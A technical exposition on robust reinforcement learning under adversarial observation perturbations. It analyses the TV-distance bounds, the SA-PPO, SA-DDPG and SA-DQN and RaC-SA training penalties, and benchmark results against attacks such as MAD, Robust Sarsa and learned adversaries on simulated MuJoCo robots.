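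Here D(s) is computed for the new policy, and c is 2max|Ã_πk|/(1−γ)². The left side is the improvement in the attacked return, which WocaR-RL tries to increase. A divergence penalty is still necessary because the first term assumes that the agent takes the actions the new policy would choose on true observations. Under attack it takes different ones, and D(s) bounds how different they are.

### What the sharper bounds gain

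The table compares the bounds for γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and R_max = 1, using exact action values. The largest possible loss is 200.

| | Permanent trap | Return after one step |
|---|---|---|
| True loss | 100.5 | 3.94 |
| Corrected bound | 200 | 200 |
| Spread of clean action values | 200 | 3.98 |
| Theorem 3 | 39,800 | 792 |
| Theorem 3 with quadratic remainder | 992 | 19.7 |
| Theorem 4 | 299.5 | 396.1 |

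Only the spread limit and the quadratic version of Theorem 3 give a useful number for the recoverable environment. Theorem 4 gives a larger value for that environment than for the trap because it subtracts the true loss. At δ = 0.001, the quadratic version improves to 0.56 for the recoverable environment, compared with a true loss of 0.40 and a corrected bound of 20. For the trap, none of the sharper bounds improves on the corrected bound.

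### Learned action values and guarantees

These figures use exact action values, which are available only in problems small enough to solve without a bound. For a neural-network policy, another network estimates the action values and advantages, so a bound computed from them is also an estimate.

If every estimated action value is provably within e of the true one, the true spread exceeds the estimated spread by at most 2e, and adding 2eδ/(1−γ) to the limit restores the guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, e = 1 adds 2 to the limit. Finding e is hard because a critic can fit its training data closely and still be wrong about actions that are rare in the data.

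A clean run from G looks the same in both environments, with the agent staying in G and earning +1 at every step. The agent never takes the action "leave", which is worth −100 in one environment and 96.02 in the other, so no amount of clean data can show whether the limit should be 200 or 3.98. Finding out requires trying the wrong action or knowing how the environment responds to it. The averaged bound can be computed without this knowledge because it uses the worst-case loss for every mistake.

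Andam and colleagues estimate both the largest advantage and R_max from the current batch. In clean runs of either example, the only action taken is "stay", whose advantage is 0, so the estimated divergence term would also be 0. This would rarely happen with their training policies, which explore, but the batch maximum can still miss the rare actions that reduce return the most.

WocaR-RL has a similar gap between theory and practice. The set of actions it considers includes every action an attack could cause, and possibly others, so the exact solution of its equation is a lower bound on the value under attack. The trained critic only approximates that solution. On two simulated walking robots, its estimates followed the trend of the returns under the strongest attack that Liang and colleagues tested, but on a different scale, because training rescales the rewards. With continuous actions,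 the method also searches for the worst action with 50 steps of gradient descent, which may miss it and make the estimate too high. Such estimates can guide training well, but they do not prove a minimum return. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the term "certified defense" for RADIAL-RL because it provides no certificates for unseen data.

A guarantee is possible when the task's design limits how much return a mistake can lose. If a sorting machine handles each item separately, an error never affects which item comes next, so the spread of action values is at most 2R_max in every state and the gap is at most 2R_max δ/(1−γ). An engineer can prove this from the machine's layout without training a critic.

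## From the bound to a training penalty

In most tasks, the damage from a mistake is less clearly limited than it is for a sorting machine, so for most neural-network policies engineers try to make δ small by training. Zhang and colleagues used Theorem 5 this way. They added a penalty that discourages the policy from changing its actions when its observation changes slightly. Applying it to three common training methods produced SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN.

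The SA-PPO penalty replaces the bound's TV distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, its maximum over all states with a sum over sampled states, and its constant α with a tuned weight κ. Only some of these changes preserve the guarantee.

### From TV distance to a squared shift

Zhang and colleagues replace the TV distance because it is hard to compute for most distributions. The KL divergence from P to Q is the average of ln(P(a)/Q(a)) over actions drawn from P, and Pinsker's inequality relates it to the TV distance:

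$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)}$$

Replacing the TV distance in Theorem 5 with the right-hand side of Pinsker's inequality makes the bound larger, so the guarantee still holds. The size of the increase depends on the policy. In the two-state example with δ = 0.01, the KL divergence is about 0.01 and Pinsker's inequality gives 0.071, seven times the true TV distance. With γ = 0.5, the corrected bound rises from 0.08 to 0.57.

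The inequality is much tighter for the robot policies that SA-PPO trains. These policies are Gaussian. A network computes a mean action μ(s), and the policy adds normally distributed noise with covariance Σ. If Σ is the same in every state, the KL divergence simplifies to

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac12\,\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

For a single motor with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is exactly d²/(2σ²), where d is the shift in the mean action. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by d/(2σ).

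In this case the TV distance also has an exact formula. The two bell curves cross halfway between their means, and the TV distance is the difference between their probabilities on one side of that point. This equals 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares the exact distance with Pinsker's bound and with Theorem 6 of the 2020 paper, whose formula is √(2/π) d/σ for small shifts.

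| Shift d/σ | Exact TV distance | Pinsker's limit | Theorem 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0040 | 0.005 | 0.0080 |
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.05 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.25 | 0.399 |
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.5 | 0.798 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 1 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.954 | 2 | 3.19 |

For small shifts, Pinsker's bound is 25% higher than the exact distance, and the formula in Theorem 6 gives twice the exact distance because of the missing factor of ½ noted earlier. Half of that formula, about 0.399d/σ, is an upper bound for every shift and is tighter than Pinsker's. Pedley and colleagues use this smaller constant.

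With several motors, the combined shift is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. If a false observation moves each of 16 motors by 0.1σ, the combined shift is 0.4σ and the TV distance is 0.16, four times the distance for one motor.

SA-PPO penalises the KL divergence itself, not its square root, which changes how the penalty weighs different states. Suppose one policy shifts by 0.1σ in each of 100 states, and another shifts by σ in one state and not at all in the other 99. The summed KL divergence is 0.5 for both, so the penalty is the same. But the average TV distance is 0.040 for the first policy and 0.0038 for the second, which makes the averaged bound about ten times larger for the first.

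A weaker guarantee remains. An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so the average TV distance is at most the square root of half the average KL divergence, which is 0.05 for both policies.

The squared form is more practical for training because its gradient keeps growing with the shift. The exact TV distance is already close to 1 at a shift of 4σ, so reducing the shift slightly hardly changes it and provides only a weak training signal.

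The penalty also depends on the noise. Halving σ quadruples the penalty, even if the mean action responds to false observations the same way. If training can adjust Σ to reduce the penalty, it can do so by adding noise, without making the mean action less sensitive to false observations.

### From all states to a sample, and from α to κ

The maximum over all states is impossible to compute for a large problem, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with a sum over the states in the collected episodes. The SA-PPO penalty becomes

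$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{PPO}} = \frac12 \sum_{s} \max_{\hat s\in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

They describe the sum as more practical and easier to optimize, and note that *Trust Region Policy Optimization* made a similar replacement. With this change, the guarantee no longer holds for every starting state, because a vulnerable state outside the sample adds nothing to the sum. The averaged bound recovers part of the guarantee, but only with fresh episodes and an allowance for sampling error.

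The training loss adds κ times this penalty to the ordinary PPO loss. Zhang and colleagues chose κ from six values between 0.003 and 1. They did not calculate it from the discount factor or the rewards.

The clean return minus 2R_max D̄/(1−γ)² is a proven lower limit on the attacked return, so a method that maximized this difference would raise a guaranteed minimum. With an arbitrary κ in place of 2R_max/(1−γ)², the difference no longer guarantees a minimum return and is only a score that balances clean return against sensitivity.

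The bound's weight is far larger than SA-PPO's. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and a policy whose mean action can shift by 0.1σ in every state, the bound subtracts about 800 from the return. PPO's objective measures improvement per step, which is roughly a hundredth of the improvement in return. On that scale the bound subtracts about 8, while SA-PPO with κ = 1 subtracts 0.005.

A small κ can be reasonable. The largest possible loss here is 200, so a deduction of 800 is far too pessimistic. The theorem identifies a quantity worth reducing, but it is little help in deciding how much clean return to sacrifice for it. After training, one can still put a proven δ into the bound, whatever weight was used.

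### Searching for the worst observation

Computing the penalty requires finding the worst false observation for each sampled state, which is a maximization inside the minimization that trains the policy. Depending on the solver, the result is either an underestimate or a proven upper bound.

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show the difference. Let its mean action be

$$\mu(x) = \max(0,x) + 2\max(0,-x)$$

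The true observation is x = 0, the adversary may show any value from −1 to 1, and σ is 1. The mean action is 0 at x = 0, 1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = −1, so the largest shift in the mean action is 2.

Gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the observation in the direction that increases the shift fastest, fails if it starts at the true observation. The squared shift is x² to the right of 0 and 4x² to the left, so its slope at 0 is zero and the search never moves. The same happens with any differentiable network, because the gradient of the squared shift contains the factor μ(ŝ) − μ(s), which is zero when ŝ = s. The computed penalty would therefore be 0 for every policy, however fragile.

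Zhang and colleagues solve this with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to every step:

$$\hat s_{k+1} = \text{proj}_{B(s)}\Big(\hat s_k + \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{R}_s(\hat s_k) + \sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\xi\Big)$$

Here 𝓡_s is the squared shift, η is the step size, ξ is standard normal noise and β controls how strong the noise is. The projection moves the observation back into B(s) if a step leaves it. (The formula in the paper has a minus sign before the gradient, which would make the search look for the smallest shift. Their pseudocode for a related attack gets the direction right by minimizing the negative of the divergence.)

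Ten steps were enough in their PPO and DDPG experiments. Training took less than ten times as long because, in many of the environments, simulating the robot took more time than updating its small policy network.

In the example, the noise may first push the search right, where it climbs to x = 1 and finds a shift of 1. If the noise pushes it left, it finds the true maximum of 2. Every observation the search finds is one the attacker could use, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. A low SGLD penalty may therefore mean that the policy is robust or that the search missed the worst observation.

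Convex relaxation replaces each nonlinear unit of the network with simpler constraints that allow everything the unit can do and possibly more. The maximum under these constraints is at least as large as the true maximum, so any error is on the safe side.

Interval bound propagation, the version that takes the least compute, tracks only the range of each unit. In the example, both units range from 0 to 1, so the method gives an upper bound of 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 on the mean action. This is too high because the two units cannot both reach 1 for the same x.

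A linear relaxation keeps track of the dependence on x. Between −1 and 1, max(0,x) lies below the line (x+1)/2, and max(0,−x) lies below (1−x)/2. The mean action is therefore at most

$$\frac{x+1}{2} + 2\cdot\frac{1-x}{2} = \frac{3-x}{2}$$

which is 2 at x = −1. The limit happens to be exact here, but in larger networks it usually lies above the true maximum.

Interval propagation takes only about twice as long as running the network. Because others had found that its loose limits make training unstable, Zhang and colleagues combined it with a tighter linear method that takes a few times as long as running the network.

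They write that minimizing the upper limit guarantees that the original penalty is minimized. Strictly, it guarantees only that the original penalty is no larger than the upper limit. Another policy could have a smaller penalty but a higher limit. Still, relaxation gives a proven limit on D(s) at each sampled state, which a bound needs and SGLD does not provide.

### Policies without random actions

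Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains policies that choose continuous actions and always take the same action for the same observation. Any change in the action gives a TV distance of 1, so Theorem 5 treats a steering change from 0.500 to 0.501 the same as one from 0.5 to −0.5, even though the larger change is far more likely to cause a crash.

To get a usable distance, Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each action. The TV distance then depends on how far the action moves relative to σ, as it does for SA-PPO. The SA-DDPG penalty is

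$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{DDPG}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_s \max_{\hat s\in B(s)} \|\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\|_2$$

The constant comes from Theorem 6, so it is twice as large as it should be. This doesn't affect training because κ absorbs constant factors, but anyone calculating a bound should halve the constant. Unlike the SA-PPO penalty, this penalty is proportional to the shift, so it keeps the linear form of the bound for small shifts.

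The bound then applies to the policy with noise. Zhang and colleagues point out that the noise need not be added until test time, and that training only has to keep the action shift small. But the bound gives no useful guarantee for a robot that runs the trained policy without noise.

A useful bound can require very large noise. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1 and a false observation moves them by at most 0.01. With σ = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the corrected bound is about 800, four times the largest possible loss. Reducing it to 10 requires σ of about 8, which would make the actions mostly noise.

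The mismatch between training and testing noted earlier also appears in *ATLA robust RL*, the code for the 2021 paper on learned adversaries. Its test commands include a switch that turns off random actions, which the instructions describe as important. The penalty may well make deterministic policies more robust, since a small change in a motor command often has a small effect. But that argument depends on how smoothly the environment responds, which the TV distance does not measure.

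The weights for SA-DDPG also show how far training departs from the theorem. Zhang and colleagues searched for weights between 0.1 and 3 on two simple tasks and between 30 and 1,000 on the others, so the candidates differ by a factor of up to 10,000 across tasks.

### A margin for the best action

A deep Q-network (DQN) also acts deterministically, so D(s) is either 0 or 1. Training cannot reduce D(s) directly, because a slight change to the network's weights usually leaves D(s) unchanged and so provides no gradient.

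SA-DQN uses a margin instead. If a* is the action the network prefers at the true state, let

$$h(s) = \max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a) - Q(\hat s,a^*)\big]$$

This is the largest lead that a false observation can give another action over a*. If h(s) is negative, a* stays ahead under every allowed observation. The penalty adds up max{h(s), −c} over the sampled states, where c is a small positive constant. With c = 1, a state where another action can lead by up to 0.5 contributes 0.5, and a state where the smallest lead of a* is 0.3 contributes −0.3. Once that smallest lead reaches 1, increasing it does not lower the penalty further.

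The margin still gives an upper limit on the TV distance:

$$D(s) \le 1 + \frac{\max\{h(s),-c\}}{c}$$

If an attack can change the action, h(s) is at least 0 and the right-hand side is at least 1. If no attack can, the right-hand side is still at least 0. The bound is loose, since a lead of 0.3 with c = 1 gives 0.7 even though D(s) is 0. It holds only if h(s) is computed by convex relaxation. If that computed value is below 0, it also certifies that no attack can change the action in that state.

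Searching for a bad observation is easier here than in SA-PPO because the gap between two action values usually has a nonzero slope at the true observation. Zhang and colleagues can therefore use projected gradient descent, an ordinary gradient search that stays inside B(s).

The margin can conflict with accurate value estimates. In the trap T of the two-state example, both actions are worth exactly −1/(1−γ), and the adversary can only show the true state. The penalty still pushes the network to estimate one action's value as c higher than the other's.

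### What the penalty rewards on its own

A policy that ignores its observations has no penalty, however badly it performs. The earlier three-state toy problem from Zhang and colleagues shows how widely such policies vary in performance. Action 2 gives a reward of 1 in state S₁, and action 1 gives a reward of 1 in S₂ and S₃. All other state-action pairs give 0. Action 1 keeps the agent where it is, and action 2 moves it to the next state in the cycle S₁ → S₂ → S₃ → S₁. The discount factor γ is again 0.99.

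The rule above reproduces all the values in the paper, but it differs from the printed transition table, which swaps the two actions in S₂ and makes action 1 lead from S₃ to S₂. The printed table contradicts the paper's reward table, which lists the rewards for action 1 in S₂ and S₃ as rewards for staying there. Taken literally, the two tables would allow a reward only every third step, and the best clean value in S₁ would be 33.7 instead of the stated 100.

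The table shows returns from S₁. The policy that takes action 2 with probability 0.1 is an addition to the paper's examples.

| Policy | Clean return | Return under attack | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best clean policy | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Action 2 with probability 0.1 in every state | 60.7 | 60.7 | 0 |
| Action 2 with probability 0.5 in every state | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Always action 2 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 0 |
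| Always action 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The evenly random policy is not the best of the constant policies. All four have a penalty of 0, so only the ordinary reward term in the training loss distinguishes a return of 60.7 from a return of 0.

The weight between the two terms matters a lot. Suppose a policy chooses the rewarded action with probability q in every state, where q is at least 0.5. Its clean return is 100q. Under attack it chooses the rewarded action with probability 1−q, so its return is 100(1−q). The TV distance is 2q−1, and the gap between the two returns is exactly 100 times that distance.

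If training maximizes the clean return minus a weight times the TV distance, the best choice of q jumps from 1 to 0.5 as the weight passes 50. Choosing q = 1 gives a return of 100 without an attack and 0 with one. The constant from the corrected bound is 20,000, far above this threshold.

A KL penalty makes the transition gradual, because the KL divergence between the two action distributions grows without limit as q approaches 1. A weight of about 7.5 gives q = 0.9, with a return of 90 when clean and 10 under attack. A weight of about 28 gives q = 0.7, with returns of 70 and 30. Theorem 5 does not determine which is preferable, so someone has to decide how much clean return to give up.

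### Learning the weight with RaC-SA

Andam and colleagues ask for that decision in a more natural form. The user of RaC-SA (RaC stands for "robustness as a constraint") sets a tolerance η, the fraction of the clean return that an attack may destroy, and the algorithm adjusts the weight. The problem is to maximize the clean return J(π) subject to

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le \Delta_{\max}, \qquad \Delta_{\max} = \eta\,|J(\pi_k)|$$

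Here π_k is the current policy. If its return is 100 and η is 0.2, the next policy may lose at most 20 under attack.

The algorithm cannot measure the true gap during training, so it uses the averaged bound with the corrected constant:

$$C(\pi) = \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[D(s)\big]$$

It handles the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight that changes during training. The policy is trained to increase J − λC, and after each round of training

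$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \nu\,(C(\pi) - \Delta_{\max})\}$$

where ν is a learning rate. If the estimated gap exceeds the tolerance, λ rises and robustness counts for more. If the gap is below the tolerance, λ falls. Holding λ fixed turns the method back into an ordinary penalty.

In the three-state family above, the true gap stays within a 20% tolerance up to q = 0.556, where the clean return is 55.6 and the attacked return is 44.4. RaC-SA's estimate is 200 times the true gap, so even with exact TV distances it allows only q = 0.50025, which makes the policy almost evenly random. At this solution λ is 0.0025, and multiplying it by the constant of 20,000 gives 50, the threshold found earlier. The multiplier is therefore right for this constraint, but the constraint is far too strict.

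Andam and colleagues note that earlier methods avoided these large constants because they can overwhelm the return in training. To keep training stable, RaC-SA rescales the gradient of C to the same length as the gradient of J, then multiplies it by λ before updating the policy.

Multiplying C by a positive number multiplies the length of its gradient by the same number. This rescaling undoes that, so the horizon constant affects the policy update only through λ. RaC-SA also uses Pinsker's inequality to replace the average TV distance with the square root of half the average KL divergence. The gradient of that square root points in the same direction as the gradient of the average KL divergence, which SA-PPO uses. The policy update is therefore SA-PPO's with a different weight.

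The constant still makes the tolerance hard to meet. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, a clean return of 100 and η = 0.2, the average TV distance must be at most 0.001. By Pinsker's inequality, this allows a shift of only 0.002σ in every state. A shift of 0.1σ gives an estimated gap of 1,000, which is 50 times the tolerance and five times the largest possible loss. λ keeps rising while the estimate is above the tolerance.

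Despite this caution, meeting the constraint does not prove that the loss is within the tolerance. Pinsker's inequality and the convex relaxation can only make the estimate of the gap too high, which is safe. But the estimate can also be too low, because RaC-SA takes R_max from the rewards in the current batch and leaves out the term for the change from π_k to the new policy. The average also has sampling error, and λ responds only after a violation.

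The tolerance depends on how the designer defines the rewards. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the true gap unchanged, but with γ = 0.99 it adds 100 to the return. For a policy with a return of 100 and η = 0.2, the permitted loss doubles from 20 to 40. If the original return is near zero, as it may be early in training, almost no loss is permitted.

Andam and colleagues tried tolerances of 10%, 20% and 50%, and found 20% the most consistent across tasks. They also built two related methods, RaC-Radial and RaC-Mono. RaC-Radial uses the same tolerance but estimates the gap with the advantage-based bound behind RADIAL-RL. RaC-Mono replaces the tolerance with a requirement that each update not lower the return under attack. RaC-SA takes about 2.5 hours to train, 19 minutes longer than a fixed penalty, but most users would otherwise spend more than those 19 minutes trying different values of κ.

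## What attacks on the trained policies show

None of these training methods comes with a proven minimum return, so researchers test the finished policies by attacking them. The standard tasks are simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine, such as the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, which earn reward mainly for moving forward. The penalty often helps, but each generation of stronger attacks has exposed weaknesses that the previous one did not.

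### The 2020 tests

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues let the adversary change each normalized sensor reading by at most 0.075 on Hopper and Humanoid, and by at most 0.05 on Walker2d. They ran five attacks on each policy, each for 50 episodes, and reported the lowest of the five average returns.

Two of the attacks, random noise and a search guided by the value estimates from training, were weak. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack searches for the observation that maximizes the KL divergence, which is the quantity SA-PPO penalizes. Robust Sarsa (RS) first learns action values by running the fixed policy, then searches for the observation that makes the policy choose the action with the lowest estimated value in the true state. The fifth attack combined MAD and RS.

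| Task | Policy | Clean return | MAD | RS | Lowest of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,168 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO, gradient search | 3,523 | 2,997 | 1,403 | 1,403 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO, convex relaxation | 3,704 | 3,443 | 1,236 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,620 | 4,469 | 914 | 914 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO, gradient search | 4,912 | 4,756 | 2,606 | 2,468 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO, convex relaxation | 4,487 | 4,343 | 2,168 | 2,076 |
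| Humanoid | PPO | 5,271 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |
| Humanoid | SA-PPO, gradient search | 6,624 | 6,586 | 6,201 | 6,074 |
| Humanoid | SA-PPO, convex relaxation | 6,401 | 6,380 | 4,707 | 4,690 |

The penalty raised the lowest return in every task, but by very different amounts. On Humanoid, SA-PPO with gradient search lost 8% of its return. On Hopper, SA-PPO with convex relaxation still lost 67%, compared with 77% for plain PPO.

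Returns can vary widely between training runs, so Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents per task with each method. The median and both quartiles of the attacked return were higher for SA-PPO. For SA-DDPG, they trained 11 agents per setting and reported the median agent. On the four-legged Ant task, attacks cut the return of plain DDPG from 1,487 to 142, while the return of SA-DDPG with convex relaxation fell from 2,254 to 1,820.

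Training with convex relaxation, which gives a proven limit on the divergence, did not reliably produce a more robust policy than training with gradient search. Gradient search did better in all three SA-PPO tasks. But with SA-DDPG on the inverted pendulum, the policy trained with relaxation kept its full return of 1,000 under attack, while the one trained with gradient search fell to 423.

An older defense, training on attacked observations, failed badly. When the attack covered half of the training steps on Hopper, the agent's clean return was only 174. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general reason this can happen: an attack that is too strong during training can make the task unsolvable and leave the agent with nothing to learn from.

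### The largest change is not always the most harmful

SA-PPO with convex relaxation kept 93% of its return on Hopper under the MAD attack but only a third under the RS attack. MAD searches for the largest change in the action distribution, whether or not that change lowers the return.

A false observation that changes the policy more can cause less loss. Suppose state G of the two-state example has a third action with exactly the same effect as "stay". If one false observation makes the agent choose this action half the time, the TV distance is 0.5 and the loss is zero. If another makes the agent leave with probability 0.01, the TV distance is only 0.01, but for γ = 0.99 the loss is about 100.5 out of a possible 200. MAD always picks the first observation, which is harmless.

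Testing SA-PPO with MAD also repeats the kind of perturbation used in training, so a good result is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks. Researchers still use attacks of this kind. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) describes attackers that use a divergence between action distributions to choose each perturbation. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes MAD as a baseline but notes that it does not explicitly aim to increase safety costs.

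RS does take harm into account, but it learns its action values from episodes without an attack, so they are accurate only if the agent sees the true state again after the current step. Suppose that at each step in G, with probability 0.01, the adversary can make the agent either take a detour that gives −1 for three steps before returning to G, or enter a trap that it would leave after one step if it saw the true state. For γ = 0.99, the loss calculated from the learned values is 5.94 for the detour and 3.98 for the trap, so RS chooses the detour, and the total loss is about 5.8. If the adversary can also deceive the agent inside the trap and keep it there, choosing the trap would give a total loss of 100.5.

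Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, make the same distinction between the effects of one false observation and a sequence of them. They argue that the 2020 paper's policies were not robust enough against later attacks because the paper defined an adversary that minimizes long-term reward but gave no practical way to build one.

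### An adversary that learns

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues built an adversary that plans ahead. They used PPO to train a second neural network to solve the adversary's own MDP. The network reads the true state and outputs a perturbation, which is then clipped to the allowed size. The attacker must be able to run the policy but doesn't need access to its weights or gradients.

Each attack was run for 50 episodes and could change observations by up to 0.15 on Ant and HalfCheetah. For RS and the learned adversary, the reported result is the lowest across several settings.

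| Task | Policy | Clean return | MAD | RS | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 |
| Ant | PPO | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
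| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

The learned adversary gave the lowest return in every row. RS made the plain PPO agents on Ant and HalfCheetah stop moving, while the learned adversary made them run backwards. SA-PPO also did worse against the learned adversary than against the older attacks, especially on Ant and Walker2d.

On Ant, the MAD attack raised SA-PPO's return from 4,292 to 4,662, and random noise raised it to 4,986. These differences are too large to be due to chance over 50 episodes. A trained policy is rarely optimal, so changing its actions can increase its return.

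Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe their adversary, because a trained network only approximates the best attack. The Walker2d results justify this caution. The learned adversary lowered the SA-PPO agent's return to 2,908, but the attacks in the 2020 paper lowered the return of its agent with convex relaxation to 2,076. The two are probably the same agent, because their clean averages and standard deviations match after rounding.

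An appendix to the 2020 paper tests RS without the extra training that keeps its value estimates stable when an action changes slightly. On Hopper, this simpler version is much weaker against plain PPO, with a return of 2,757 instead of 779. On Humanoid it is stronger and lowers plain PPO's return to 716, below the main table's lowest return of 884.

The learned adversary can also be used in training. In alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), the agent and the adversary are trained in turn. The most robust agents combined ATLA, a memory of past observations and a penalty like SA-PPO's. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents per setting and reported the one with median robustness. Adding the penalty to an ATLA agent with memory raised its lowest return under attack from 716 to 3,765 on Ant and from 2,485 to 4,806 on HalfCheetah. The TV bound does not directly explain these gains,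 because it covers only policies without memory.

ATLA without memory or the penalty was less successful. Its attacked returns on Hopper and Walker2d were 976 and 2,213, below SA-PPO's 1,076 and 2,908, although the paper's text states that they were higher.

### The 2026 tests

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues attacked policies trained with eight methods on three tasks, using 2,328 attackers for each method and task. Earlier studies had used between 30 and 216. Of the 2,328 attackers, 432 used RS, 600 used the learned adversary of 2021 (now called SA-RL), and 1,296 used PA-AD. In PA-AD, a trained network chooses the direction in which to push the action, and a numerical search finds an observation that produces the push.

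The 2,328 attackers cover 776 combinations of settings, with three random starts for each. Each attack ran for 1,000 episodes. Testing one method on one task took about 1,382 hours of processor time.

The table gives each policy's clean return, followed by its lowest return across the three attack families. The perturbation limits match those in the earlier studies.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
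|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty alone | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
| RADIAL-RL | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| RADIAL-RL + SA penalty | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| WocaR-RL + SA penalty | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
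| RaC-Mono | 5,335 → 4,670 | 2,782 → 1,157 | 4,434 → 1,603 |

Attacks reduced the return of policies trained with the SA penalty alone by 23% on HalfCheetah, 68% on Hopper and 93% on Walker2d. Yet adding the same penalty to RADIAL-RL or WocaR-RL raised the attacked return in every task and against every attack family. WocaR-RL gained the most. Without the penalty, it lost nearly all of its return on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

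A higher attacked return doesn't always mean a smaller gap. On HalfCheetah, RADIAL-RL alone lost only 26 points under attack. With the penalty it lost 658, but its clean return was enough higher that its attacked return also rose, from 4,028 to 4,614. The TV bound limits only the gap, so it could not have been used to predict this improvement.

RaC-SA adjusts the penalty's weight during training. Compared with the SA penalty alone, its return under attack was about 1,006 points higher on HalfCheetah and 3,465 points higher on Walker2d. On Hopper it did slightly worse under attack and lost more than a third of its clean return. RaC-Radial had the highest return under attack on Hopper and Walker2d, but on HalfCheetah it was less robust than RADIAL-RL with or without the penalty.

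RaC-SA's gains may not come entirely from its adaptive weight. Andam and colleagues trained the fixed-penalty agents on perturbations that grew slowly and reached full size only after three quarters of training, but they trained RaC-SA without this schedule. They also capped the multiplier λ, trying caps from 0.05 to 1, and while λ stays at its cap, RaC-SA in effect uses a fixed penalty.

The results also depend on how the agents were selected. Andam and colleagues first selected agents by clean return, then discarded those that did poorly against 40 RS attackers, and reported the best survivor under the full set of attacks. Selecting by clean return first may favor weak penalties. For the SA penalty alone, they tried weights from 0.001 to 0.1, while the 2020 study went up to 1. The collapse on Walker2d is therefore a result for one agent, and a stronger penalty might have avoided it.

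The tolerance set for RaC-SA did not predict the loss. Matching the main results with a separate table of returns under RS, which covers tolerances of 10%, 20% and 50%, shows which tolerance each reported agent used. The HalfCheetah agent had a tolerance of 50% and lost 4%, the Hopper agent had a tolerance of 20% and lost 53%, and the Walker2d agent had a tolerance of 10% and lost 33%. However, the constraint applies to a different quantity from the return in these tests.

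### What the numbers say about the bound

A failed attack does not show that a policy is safe, because a stronger attack may exist. The average return under any allowed attack is an upper limit on the return under the strongest one, so the measured loss is a lower limit on the worst-case loss. RaC-SA lost only 4% of its return on HalfCheetah when tested against 2,328 attackers, but another attack might push its return below 4,802.

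Sampling error makes this limit slightly inexact. The lowest of many noisy averages tends to be a little too low, although running 1,000 episodes per attack keeps the effect small. Andam and colleagues also report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the episodes. If a robot usually walks well but falls in a fifth of its episodes, this mean can exclude the falls, while the expected return in the theorem includes them.

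The experiments also add up rewards without discounting, whereas the theorem uses discounted returns. Suppose a robot would earn 1 per step for 1,000 steps, but an attack makes it fall halfway through and it earns nothing more. The undiscounted return drops by 50%. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return drops by only about 0.7%, because the later rewards count for almost nothing. If the robot falls after 50 steps, the undiscounted return drops by 95% and the discounted return by about 60%. The totals in these tables are therefore not enough to calculate the discounted gap.

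The 2026 study also tests deterministic policies with continuous actions, for which the bound is uninformative. Keeping the policies' actions random would not be enough to make it informative. For γ = 0.99, the corrected bound is informative only if δ is below 0.01, which for one motor means that the mean action shifts by less than about 2.5% of the noise's standard deviation.

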